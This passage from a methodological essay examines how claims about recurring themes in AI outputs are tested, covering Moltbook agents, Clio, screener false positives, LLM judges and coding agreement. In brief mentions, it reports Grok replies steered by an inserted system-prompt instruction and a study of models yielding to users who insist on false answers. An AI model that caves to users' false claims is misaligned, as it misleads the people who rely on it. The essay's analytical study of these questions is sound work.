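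Owners can rewrite these files, and Lewis doesn't say how many did. Every agent that kept the defaults had text in its context inviting it to reflect on its identity, so the 32,759 posts in the largest theme represent far fewer independent turns to philosophy. Lewis thinks the reflective tone more likely comes from such files than from the models' training text, because philosophy on the internet is mostly argument. This explanation is plausible, but Claude Opus 4 also became reflective in conversations with itself, with only a line or two of instruction.

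In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the influence of SOUL.md, the agents' personality file. They put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, changing only SOUL.md for some, only the model for others, and only the operating rules for the rest. With different SOUL.md files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. With different models, it ranged from 92 to 216. They conclude that SOUL.md has the most influence.

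The file clearly matters, but the ranking depends on which files the team chose. The 9-word agent had instructions to speak rarely, and a milder file would have produced a narrower range. Each version was a single agent, so we can't tell how much two identical agents would have differed. The team measured length, style and choice of community, but not whether an agent kept returning to a theme.

*Form Without Function* (2026) seems to point the other way. It found that agents' public profiles were much alike, with 62% describing themselves in terms of AI or technology, and that the profiles hardly predicted what the agents posted. The words in an agent's profile and posts overlapped by only 2.3%. But that figure is the number of words the two share divided by the number that appear in either. If a profile has 12 different words and the posts have 500, the overlap can't exceed 2.4%, even if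 every profile word appears in the posts. A public profile is also much shorter than a SOUL.md file and need not resemble it.

### What the owners supplied

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, asked the agents' owners. They first measured how varied the agents' writing was, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. A Reddit user's posts in one week averaged 0.79, and a Moltbook agent's averaged 0.49. The agents' scores fell further over their first few weeks.

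The team then interviewed 11 owners. One had set up his agent to write about food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and broadened its subject to finance. Another talked to his agent at length about books that had influenced him, which he described as giving it "a library card". A third said, "A narrow seed gives you a monoculture". A reader of the forum might have taken the first agent's focus on food prices for a quirk of the model.

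In a survey of 53 owners, 50 said they had changed their agent's setup. Their agents had all passed a test for regular activity, so owners can do a good deal to steer an agent that posts on a schedule. Fewer than one in five of the owners contacted gave a usable response, and all had agents that were more distinctive than average. Still, the survey suggests that anyone counting themes on Moltbook should count owners or files as well as posts.

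### Six routes between conversations

A theme can also spread through what agents read. On 29 January, an agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household in Singapore and had prayer reminders in its configuration, compared error correction to *isnad*, the chain of narrators that scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet Muhammad. Eudaemon_0 adopted AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours and made *isnad* popular as a model for computer security. Lewis found the word in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents. More than two thirds named neither agent, and the rest named eudaemon_0 about 42 times as often as AI-Noon. Judging by the dates, the word probably spread from one household's assistant, but without them its frequency might suggest that language models tend to bring up Islamic scholarship on their own.

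Search results, which may include a model's own earlier words, can carry a theme in the same way. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints Grok 4's system prompt, which tells the model to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" that turn up in a search. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) quotes an edit from the same summer that tells the model not to rely on the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI evidently thought the problem worth guarding against, but these instructions don't show how often it occurred.

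An ordinary user can check for each of the main routes:

| Route | What a user could look for |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Many users report the theme at once, whatever they asked about, and it starts or stops suddenly. It is missing when the same model runs in another app. |
| Identity files | The theme, or a line that invites it, is in SOUL.md or a similar file. It fades when the user swaps in a plain file. |
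| Saved memory | The theme is in the list of saved memories or custom instructions. It disappears in a chat with memory off. |
| Common feed | Sorting posts by date leads back to one early source, and later posts share its unusual wording. |
| Retrieved documents | The theme is in the pages the answer cites. It disappears with search turned off. |
| Notes from an earlier instance | The theme is in a summary or a file such as MEMORY.md that the agent wrote in a previous session. It disappears when the agent starts without the notes. |

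A theme that comes from an earlier instance's notes is the easiest to mistake for a lasting interest. If an agent writes about the Ship of Theseus on Monday and records this in its notes, reading them can prompt it to write about the ship again on Tuesday. By Friday it has a record that looks like an interest in the subject, but all of it may have come from one chance choice of words.

Some agent systems share identity files deliberately. In *L3M* (2026), many agents can "wear" the same persona, which puts the same instructions, personality and memories at the top of each agent's system prompt. It would not be surprising if a hundred agents with the same persona agreed on something.

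### A two-by-two test

Finding a shared text that mentions the theme doesn't prove that the text caused the model to raise it, because the model might have done so anyway. We can test this by varying both the text and the model.

Suppose an agent keeps writing about waking up without memories. We take the model it runs on, A, and a model from another company, B. We give each of them 200 new conversations with the agent's SOUL.md file and 200 without it, using the same opening requests and turning off memory, search and the feed. "Without" should mean a file of similar length and tone that leaves out memory, because a blank file would also remove the persona. Then we count the share of transcripts that contain the theme. Here are three possible results, with invented figures:

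| Result | A with the file | A without | B with the file | B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file supplies the theme | 40% | 2% | 38% | 2% |
| The model supplies the theme | 40% | 37% | 3% | 2% |
| The theme needs both | 40% | 3% | 5% | 2% |

If the file supplies the theme, either model will write about waking without memories when it has the file and will rarely do so without it. The agent's posts are then weak evidence about model A in particular. If the model supplies the theme, removing the file will make little difference, and A has a habit that B lacks. If the theme needs both, the file brings out a tendency in A but has almost no effect on B.

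To measure how differently the two models respond to the file, we subtract one effect from the other:

(A with − A without) − (B with − B without)

When the theme needs both, this difference is (40 − 3) − (5 − 2), or 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. When the file supplies the theme, the difference is 2 points, well within the margin of error. Results in between can be ambiguous, because two rates can rise by very different numbers of percentage points but nearly the same proportion, as ChatGPT's goblin rates did with and without the Nerdy prompt.

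The conversations with the file all test the same file, just as Grok's replies that morning all tested the same prompt. To generalize to other files that mention memory, we would need to write several and repeat the test with each.

Existing evidence covers only part of the table. The Grok incident compares one model with and without an instruction, and Wilson and colleagues varied the file and the model separately but never together. Joan could run a small version of the full comparison by asking her assistant for ten stories with memory on and ten with it off, then asking another assistant for ten with the note about her son pasted in and ten without it. Ten stories each would reveal only a large difference, but that would be enough to detect a note that puts lighthouses into every story.

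### Is the response to a shared text a fact about the model?

One could object that this treats context as a distortion, when a model always writes in some context. Even a blank system prompt is a context, and one that few people use. On this view, we should want to know how a model responds to the text it is given. OpenClaw's template doesn't mention the Ship of Theseus, yet Lewis found the phrase in 858 Moltbook posts and comments. An agent told that it wakes up fresh each session could have joked about its poor memory instead. Even in Grok's case, xAI's instruction supplied the subject but perhaps not the opinion. In a reply quoted by Fortune (2025), Grok wrote that no credible evidence supported the claim of a white genocide, and named Musk among those amplifying it.

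Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) support this view with an experiment in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They built a simulated social network, gave its agents the profiles and past posts of real Moltbook agents, and rotated which of several models ran each persona. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b. They could identify the model from the wording of the posts 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time.

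Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because there were only five models and many more personas. Random guessing would identify the model about 20% of the time and the persona about 2.4% of the time, so the persona also clearly affected the writing. The study measured wording and popularity rather than themes, and it included no agents without a persona. It does show that models given the same text respond in consistently different ways.

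The objection is right as long as the claim about the model includes the context. Suppose that, given the same file, model A writes about losing its memory in 40% of conversations and model B in 5%. That is a fact about model A, and a useful one for anyone who plans to run it with that file. But if model A's rate without the file were 3%, it would be wrong to say simply that model A is preoccupied with losing its memory. We don't yet have any of these figures for Moltbook's posts about consciousness. Researchers could get them by running default OpenClaw agents on two models, with and without the lines about waking up fresh and becoming someone.

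## Clio and other tools that find themes in large collections of conversations

Counting how often a theme appears requires reading transcripts, and a company that runs a chat assistant has far too many for people to read. Anthropic's tool Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", uses language models to read them instead. Any theme Clio finds therefore depends partly on those models.

### How Clio works

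Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. The usual question is what the user was asking for overall.
2. Another program turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
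3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Anthropic chooses *k*, which can run into the thousands.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short description and a name that sets the cluster apart.
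5. Claude groups the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map or a tree.

Each step discards detail. In one public conversation, a user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put this in a cluster about deep philosophical and existential questions, and then in a top-level category called "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". It put a question about reducing the load on a graphics chip in the same top-level category.

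Clio removes some of the detail to protect privacy. It instructs the summarising model to omit personal information, and it drops clusters that contain too few conversations or come from too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, uses 50 conversations as an example. A model then scores each cluster description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the ones that reveal too much. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

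Under these protections, a summary could have mentioned a cultural theorist but not named Mark Fisher, because the instructions for open-ended summaries forbid proper nouns. The usual question is also about what the user wanted, so the summary would probably omit a lighthouse that the assistant added to an email about a deadline. To find the lighthouse, analysts would have to think of asking a different question, such as what images the assistant used.

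Clio also has an optional *screener*, which uses a model to answer one yes-or-no question about each full conversation. Anthropic could use it to count the conversations that mention Fisher once someone suspected a pattern.

How common a theme looks also depends on how Anthropic samples conversations. In some studies it picked conversations at random, and in others it picked replies at random and kept the conversations they came from. Sampling by reply makes a conversation with 40 replies up to 40 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply, so a theme that tends to emerge late in long conversations, as spiritual bliss did, would look more common.

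### What the tests of Clio measured

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread evenly over 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the topics. Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20, which placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such conversations, which made the test data worse.

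The test is good evidence that Clio can recover broad, common topics. But each topic made up about 5% of the data, so the test shows little about a theme that appears in one conversation in a thousand. The conversations may also be tidier than real ones, because Claude wrote them.

People also checked summaries of real conversations, and judged 93 of 100 randomly chosen summaries accurate, and 98 of 100 for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, usually keeping the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster clearly didn't belong there.

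Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's results a starting point that needs further validation. They add that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

### Distress and joy in 250,000 transcripts

Anthropic nevertheless used Clio to study rare behavior for the May 2025 system card. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts of real users talking to an early version of Claude Opus 4, and flagged 1,382 (0.55%) for signs of distress in Claude's replies and 1,787 (0.71%) for signs of extreme happiness or joy. Clio then grouped the flagged transcripts by apparent cause. Repeated requests for harmful or graphic content were the most common cause of apparent distress.

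The section on this screening doesn't give the screener's question or its error rates. For a theme this rare, even a small error rate can change the result completely.

Two numbers describe a screener's errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of transcripts with the theme that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of transcripts without the theme that it flags anyway. Suppose that 0.1% of the 250,000 transcripts really contain distress, the sensitivity is 90%, and the false-positive rate is 0.5%:

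| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| No distress | 1,249 | 248,501 | 249,750 |
| Total | 1,474 | 248,526 | 250,000 |

The screener is right about 99.5% of all transcripts, but only 225 of its 1,474 flags (15%) are correct. Transcripts without distress are so common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers all the real cases. The total number of flags is close to the 1,382 that Anthropic found, so a true distress rate of 0.1% would be compatible with Anthropic's result if the screener made errors at these rates.

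### Correcting the rate

If we know the error rates, we can work backwards from the flags. Let *p* be the share of transcripts flagged, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *π* the true share. The flags consist of correct ones and false ones, so *p* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*, which rearranges to

*π* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Holzwarth and colleagues used a correction of the same form to estimate how many abstracts had gone through a model.

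With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an observed 0.55% becomes 0.05/89.5, or about 0.06%. The answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate, as these results for Anthropic's 1,382 flags show, with sensitivity kept at 90%:

| False-positive rate | Corrected rate of distress | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 82% |
| 0.3% | 0.28% | 46% |
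| 0.5% | 0.06% | 10% |
| 0.6% | Below zero | Not possible |

A result below zero means that the assumed error rates are wrong or that chance pushed the observed rate below what they would produce. The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.55%, because the screener would then have flagged more transcripts than it did, even if none contained distress.

False positives can also distort comparisons between themes. The screener flagged joy about 1.3 times as often as distress. If both screens had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the corrected rate of joy would be 0.24%, four times that of distress. But the two screens may have had different error rates, so we can't tell from the flags how much more common joy was.

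Anthropic could narrow this range by having authorised staff read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. If they read 200 and found real signs of distress in 30, the Wilson interval for the share of correct flags would be about 11% to 21%, or between about 150 and 285 correct flags. Finding the cases the screener missed is harder. If staff read 300 unflagged transcripts and found no distress, the true rate among all unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1%, or nearly 2,500 missed cases. They would do better to read transcripts that a second, looser screener had flagged.

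### Why cluster names invite over-reading

A coherent cluster doesn't show that the conversations in it were flagged correctly. If a screener misclassified routine apologies as distress, it would flag many similar conversations about failed tasks, and Clio would group them under a sensible name.

One of Anthropic's example clusters, "Repeatedly failed technical analysis and assessment attempts", contains 3.33% of the flagged distress transcripts, or about 46. Another Claude model wrote the cluster's description, which says the assistant "experienced significant distress" from giving unreliable answers. Anthropic's own text is more careful, referring to "apparent distress" and saying that any connection with experience is unclear.

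The procedure encourages this because the screener has already selected the transcripts for distress by the time a model describes a cluster, and the analysis is about what caused that distress. This leaves the model little room to conclude that there was no distress. Similarly, the judge model had to place every conversation in some phase of spiritual bliss.

The published instructions for naming clusters also encourage vivid names. The model must be "as descriptive as possible" in at most ten words, and the name must fit most of the summaries and distinguish them from those in nearby clusters. When the model merges clusters into broader ones, it is told to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This suits a safety team looking for abuse, but the name may be wrong for a sizeable minority of the conversations, and it emphasises what is unusual about the cluster rather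 than what is most common in it.

A cluster's share of the joyful transcripts also doesn't show how likely its subject is to produce expressions of joy, because we don't know how many conversations there were about that subject. A cluster named "Recursive philosophical consciousness exploration and connection" accounts for 3.87% of the joyful transcripts, or about 69, and one about technical troubleshooting accounts for 2.24%, or about 40. If the sample had 1,000 conversations about consciousness and 50,000 about troubleshooting, the rates of joyful conversations would be 6.9% and 0.08%. Several clusters can also cover the same subject, so the 69 may not be all of the joyful conversations about consciousness.

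To check a cluster's name, someone should turn it into a definition and have people who can't see the cluster labels apply it to every transcript in the sample. If they find the theme almost as often outside the cluster as inside it, the name is not an accurate description of the cluster.

### Tools that outsiders can use

Clio works on conversations that only Anthropic holds, but anyone who has a collection of transcripts can use similar methods. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the research lab Transluce for finding unexpected behaviour in transcripts of AI agents. The user supplies the transcripts and a question in plain language. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a typical analysis, in which one model reads each transcript separately and answers the question, and another groups the answers into categories. The output includes a table with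 links to the transcripts, so the user can check any result against them.

Docent can also turn a vague description of a behaviour into a *rubric*, a detailed set of rules for a judge model. Joan's "keeps mentioning lighthouses" could become "mentions a lighthouse before the user has mentioned a lighthouse or the sea". In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann says that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). People can label some transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the judge's.

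Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably come up with a difference even if there isn't one. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses but advises against using them to validate one. To test whether a model spends less time exploring files, for example, the user should have a judge estimate the time in each transcript separately and then compare the results.

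Other methods look for differences between two sets of texts. The log-odds score does this for single words, but it can't find a habit such as asking the user to clarify a question, which can be worded in many ways. One approach is to give a language model pairs of replies to the same prompts, have it describe how they differ, and summarise its answers in a short list.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this approach with one that uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features. Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as dogs or legal language. The researchers ran two sets of texts through a Llama model, recorded which of 61,521 labelled features each text activated, and looked for features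 that were more common in one set than in the other. A language model turned the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge model checked every reply against each hypothesis.

Using replies to 1,000 prompts, this method found that Grok 4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than the comparison models and clarified ambiguities 20 points more often. On average, the differences the method proposed were larger than those proposed by the language model alone, and it cost one-eighth to one-half as much.

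Features can pick out how a text is written as well as what it is about. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the features returned a text that was stuck in one. Someone looking for conversations like Opus 4's pages of spirals would want the kind of result the features returned. However, the service the researchers used couldn't process texts longer than 2,048 tokens, which rules out most long conversations.

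### Testing a suggestion on new text

The judge in the Grok comparison checked the same replies that were used to find the differences. A 46-point gap is much too large to be a chance result of the search, but a small gap found by searching 61,521 features might be one. As in the Mark Fisher case, the remedy is to test the difference on text that wasn't used to find it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that takes in texts and an outcome to predict, such as headlines and the clicks they received. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the texts' embeddings, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. The output is a list of hypotheses in plain language, for example that headlines get more clicks if they mention someone being surprised. The researchers used 8,800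 headline examples to find hypotheses and set aside another 4,400 to test them.

Across three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on the texts they had set aside, compared with at most 24 for the other methods they tried. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 60 false hypotheses would pass by chance, so most of the 45 are probably real associations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally that a method that generates many hypotheses needs statistics designed for testing many at once.

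Movva and colleagues also calculated how much predictive power can be lost when a model puts a feature into words. Suppose headlines do well 30 percentage points more often when a feature is active than when it isn't. The model's description won't match the feature perfectly. Its *recall* is how often it fits when the feature is active, and its *precision* is how often the feature is active when it fits. If both are at least 90%, and the feature and the description each apply to only a small share of headlines, the gap for the description will be at least about 20 points. If either is only 70%, the gap could shrink to almost nothing.

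Researchers could use the same method to look for differences between two models, with the model's identity as the outcome. The conversations would need to match in subject, or the top hypothesis might just be that one model's users ask more about programming. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for such background variables when selecting features.

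A new sample of training data can confirm that a phrase appears there, but only new output from the model can show that the model has learned to use it. When the researchers who ran the Grok comparison examined training data for Tulu 3, an open model, they noticed that answers to some mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct". To find out whether the model had picked up the phrase, they wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. Tulu 3 used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it for programming problems too. A related Llama model never used it.

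### Agreement beyond chance

All these methods end with someone, or a judge model, deciding whether a theme is present. The written definitions they use are called a *codebook*. Researchers often report how frequently two coders agree, but for a rare theme the figure is almost always high. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks the theme. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

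Suppose Joan and a judge model each read the same 1,000 stories and each mark 20 as containing a symbolic lighthouse, but only 10 stories are marked by both. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither marked, so their agreement is 98%, even though the judge marked only half of the stories Joan marked. By chance they would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608)/0.0392, or about 0.49.

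Judge models' results also vary from run to run. Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) had three models sort 116 quotations from online forums into seven categories, ten times each, and compared the results with human coding. Average agreement (kappa) was between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on the model and on whether the instructions included examples. With no examples, individual runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.36 to 0.47, even at a temperature of zero.

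The same study shows real classifier error on a rare category. People put only four quotations under "sharing negative feedback", while two of the models each put 19 there and Gemini put 21. All three models put too few in the largest category, "expressing concerns". Four quotations are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but the models erred in the same direction, so averaging their answers wouldn't have solved the problem.

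### When a model writes the codebook

If a model also chooses the categories, the results depend on which model it is. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same samples from six sets of workplace interviews and asked each model to write a codebook for each set. The codebooks averaged between 15 and 25 categories, depending on the model. Each model then applied its own codebooks and Claude Opus 4.8's to all 13,166 passages.

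The researchers measured consistency with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two coders. Alpha was between 0.76 and 0.92 across repeated runs of the same model using its own codebook, and about 0.69 between different models using Opus's codebooks. So a model can apply its categories very consistently even if another model would have drawn different distinctions or applied the same ones differently.

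High agreement doesn't show that the categories are right. A judge that counted every mention of the sea as a lighthouse could still be perfectly consistent. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding to compare with, and say they can't tell which codebook was best.

### Statistics on a judge's scores

Many researchers check that an LLM judge agrees well with people and then treat its scores as human scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that this produces too many false findings. On many measures of agreement for numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One possible reason is that a more consistent judge adds less random noise, so a small bias in favour of one model looks like a significant difference.

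Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses a method called *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random subset of the texts, and the software uses the difference between their labels and the judge's to correct the overall result. In its simplest form, for the share of texts with a theme, the calculation is

corrected share = judge's share in all texts + (people's share − judge's share in the labelled subset)

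Suppose a judge finds lighthouses in 12% of 1,000 stories. Joan labels 100 of those stories and finds lighthouses in nine. The judge marks the same nine and four more, so the corrected share is 12% + (9% − 13%), or 8%.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 2.0 points |
| Joan's 100 labels alone | 9% | 5.6 points |
| Judge corrected with Joan's labels | 8% | 4.3 points |

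The judge's own figure has the smallest margin of error because that margin does not include the judge's bias. The corrected estimate is less precise, but it is better than any Joan could have obtained from her labels alone.

The software requires at least 15 human labels, but rare themes need many more. If a theme appears in 0.1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one that contains it. To estimate the rate of distress in the Opus 4 transcripts, people would have to label a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

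### Sixty models under pressure

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) combined several of these checks to study how 60 models respond to pushy users. In one scene, a user who claims to teach mathematics insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous when corrected. Every model received the same four messages in each scene, regardless of its replies. Parikh examined whether the models gave in or held firm, and how they behaved in either case.

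Parikh wrote the codebook after reading 40 transcripts and revised it only once. Six models from three companies applied it to every transcript and had to quote the words that justified each label. A label counted if at least three of the six models chose it. Parikh and two assistants separately coded 50 transcripts that had not been used to write the codebook.

The models agreed with one another more than the people did (an alpha of 0.66 versus 0.46), but they could be making the same mistakes. Parikh then settled the disagreements using written rules, and afterwards the majority of the models matched Parikh's labels at 0.83. This figure is partly circular, as Parikh acknowledges, because at least three of the models had already proposed 112 of the 113 labels that Parikh added to the human coding.

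The results for separate labels are more useful than the average. Kappa between people and models was 0.87 for holding firm while warning the user, but only 0.21 for holding firm while explaining. A claim that one company's models explain themselves more than another's would therefore have little support. Three other models did little better than chance at predicting which labels people would apply consistently.

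After the first results, Parikh wrote six more scenes to test the findings again and registered the analysis in advance. Six of the 17 labels for manner had differed clearly by company in the first three scenes, and four of those six did so again in the new ones. Anthropic's models, for example, were more likely to name the user's feelings, give a warning and offer an alternative. The differences between companies remained when Parikh excluded each company's models in turn from judging.

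For the simplest check, Parikh searched the replies for a few empathetic phrases without using a judge. The models that used these phrases most were generally the ones the judges had labelled as empathetic (correlation 0.71). Parikh has not yet applied a correction like Arawjo's to the judges' labels, so the exact rates are less certain than the main differences between companies.

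## How amateur and laboratory claims compare, and a standard for both

The size of the organisation behind a claim is a poor guide to how good the evidence is. Parikh studied 60 models with two assistants, using a written codebook and six new scenes, and registered the analysis of those scenes in advance. Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview's fondness for Mark Fisher based on "several" conversations.

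The table compares the best evidence for each claim. "Denominator" means the number of conversations or texts searched, including those without the theme.

| Claim | Who made it | Material | Denominator | Baseline | Context controlled | Fixed definition | Cause tested | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Fisher | Anthropic staff | Staff conversations | No | No | Not stated | No | No | No |
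| "Delve" | Social media users, then academics | 15.1 million abstracts, plus model outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the model outputs | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Spiritual bliss | Users, then Anthropic | 200 self-interactions per model | Yes | Other Claude models | Yes | Changed between 2025 and 2026 | No | Excerpts only |
| Goblins | Users and OpenAI staff | ChatGPT traffic | Yes, but unpublished | Earlier models | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
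| Spiral personas | Adele Lopez, on a forum | 115 cases, mostly from Reddit | No | No | No | No | No | Posts, but no case list |
| Grok and "white genocide" | Users of X, then xAI | Public replies | No | No | No | No | Yes, by removal | Replies, but not the instruction |
| Consciousness on Moltbook | Onlookers, then academics | Over 100,000 posts | Yes | No | No | Varied by study | No | Posts |
| Distress and joy in Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 250,000 user transcripts | Yes | No | No | Unpublished | No | No |

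The rows for Fisher and the spiral personas are nearly the same, although one claim comes from a leading laboratory and the other from a forum post. Lopez's claim about the spiral personas is easier to check, because many of the posts she read are still public. The claim about "delve", which has the strongest row, began as a joke on social media, and the academics who followed it up worked mostly with data that anyone can download.

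The quality of evidence also varies within a single laboratory's work. Anthropic put the remark about Fisher only a few pages after its comparison of 200 self-interactions per model. The same document reports that the model handled 97.84% of harmful requests safely, plus or minus 0.12 points, but gives no figure for how often the model mentions Fisher.

Professional training doesn't prevent these mistakes either. The people who overestimated apes' command of language were academics, and *Lessons from a Chimp* describes how close some of them were to their subjects. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe like their own child, and Francine Patterson called herself the mother of Koko, a gorilla. When Herb Terrace reviewed his recordings of Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. AI researchers have weaknesses too, such as neglecting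 statistics. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any.

### What users notice first

Users posted examples of the spiritual bliss state before Anthropic reported it. In July 2025, two months after publishing the Opus 4 card, Anthropic added footnote 28, which links to three posts on X as examples of the state in other Claude models and other settings. The footnote doesn't date the posts, but their ID numbers encode when they were posted, which was 19 March, 27 November and 19 December 2024. The earliest came 14 months before the card.

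Anthropic trained Opus 4 partly on public web text collected up to March 2025, so the model could have learned from descriptions of earlier models entering the state. That can't explain the first sightings, though, and nobody has shown that it affected Opus 4.

Users are good at finding rare behavior partly because there are so many users. If a model does something odd in 1 conversation in 10,000, a laboratory test with 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of including a case, while a million ordinary conversations would include about 100. Some of the users who see it will post about it.

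Users also have longer and stranger conversations with models than most tests include. A test that stops after one reply can't reveal spiritual bliss, which typically took dozens of turns to develop, or the serial stories that Mythos Preview told when someone kept sending it the word "hi".

A fixed test also measures only what somebody thought to include. OpenAI says other faults in its models show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement, but the goblins "crept in subtly". Its staff counted the word "goblin" only because someone had noticed it.

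Laboratory researchers can explore in this way too. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls setting up open-ended conversations between copies of Claude and software to sort them by topic and mood. He was struck that the conversations all seemed to follow much the same course. His method had an advantage over a user's memory because the software sorted the dull conversations as well as the striking ones.

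Some amateurs go on to run experiments. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, started with prompts like "talk about anything". Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to build things, and in one conversation they repeatedly revised a "Growth Contract" that neither copy had the information to fill in. The post reports that different models settle into different patterns, which Ko and Geiping also found in their more controlled study.

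The post's writer published the transcripts, and a reader called wyatt_walls examined them. The copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were two AIs, so the reader suspected that the experiment had used a different system prompt from the one described. The reader also questioned a supposed attractor in which a model claims to be human. The message making that claim began with a label for the human's turn, so the model might just have been continuing the format of a transcript. The post's writer replied that this had happened only once, in a small number of runs.

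This exchange exposed two possible errors, and it could happen only because the transcripts were public. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its 200 conversations per model this way.

### What laboratories can do that users can't

However many examples a user collects, only a laboratory can measure how common a theme is across all its users and then examine the rewards and training data behind it.

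Laboratories can also examine earlier versions of a model. For its safety tests of Opus 4, Anthropic used versions saved at various points in training, including some not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Counting how often a theme appears in each version's output would show roughly when it emerged. To test a suspected cause, the laboratory could then retrain the model without it. Outsiders can do this only with open models, and usually only with small ones.

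The main weakness of laboratory claims is that outsiders can rarely check them. Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but self-interactions have no user, so Anthropic could publish all of them. OpenAI could also publish the absolute rate of goblin mentions without compromising anyone's privacy.

Companies also have an interest in how their models' behavior is explained. A report that a model has a taste for cultural theory is good publicity. When a quirk is embarrassing, the company has a reason to prefer an explanation with a single cause that it has already removed. OpenAI's account of the goblins may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want the missing experiment. Amateurs have interests too, since a strange discovery attracts readers and a user may be attached to a persona after months of conversation.

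Finally, an anecdote gains authority from the document it appears in. Anthropic warned at the start of the section that the observations were only illustrative, but this was 14 pages before the paragraph on Fisher, and Carrigan quoted the paragraph without the warning. If an anonymous user had posted the same two sentences, few people would have treated them as a finding.

### A test that one person can run

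Official guidance on testing models has improved, but it mostly concerns what models can do. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on work by the network's ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers neither tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way nor the interpretation of results, and a claim about a recurring theme involves both. Much of the advice still applies, and Joan could use it to test whether her assistant overuses lighthouses.

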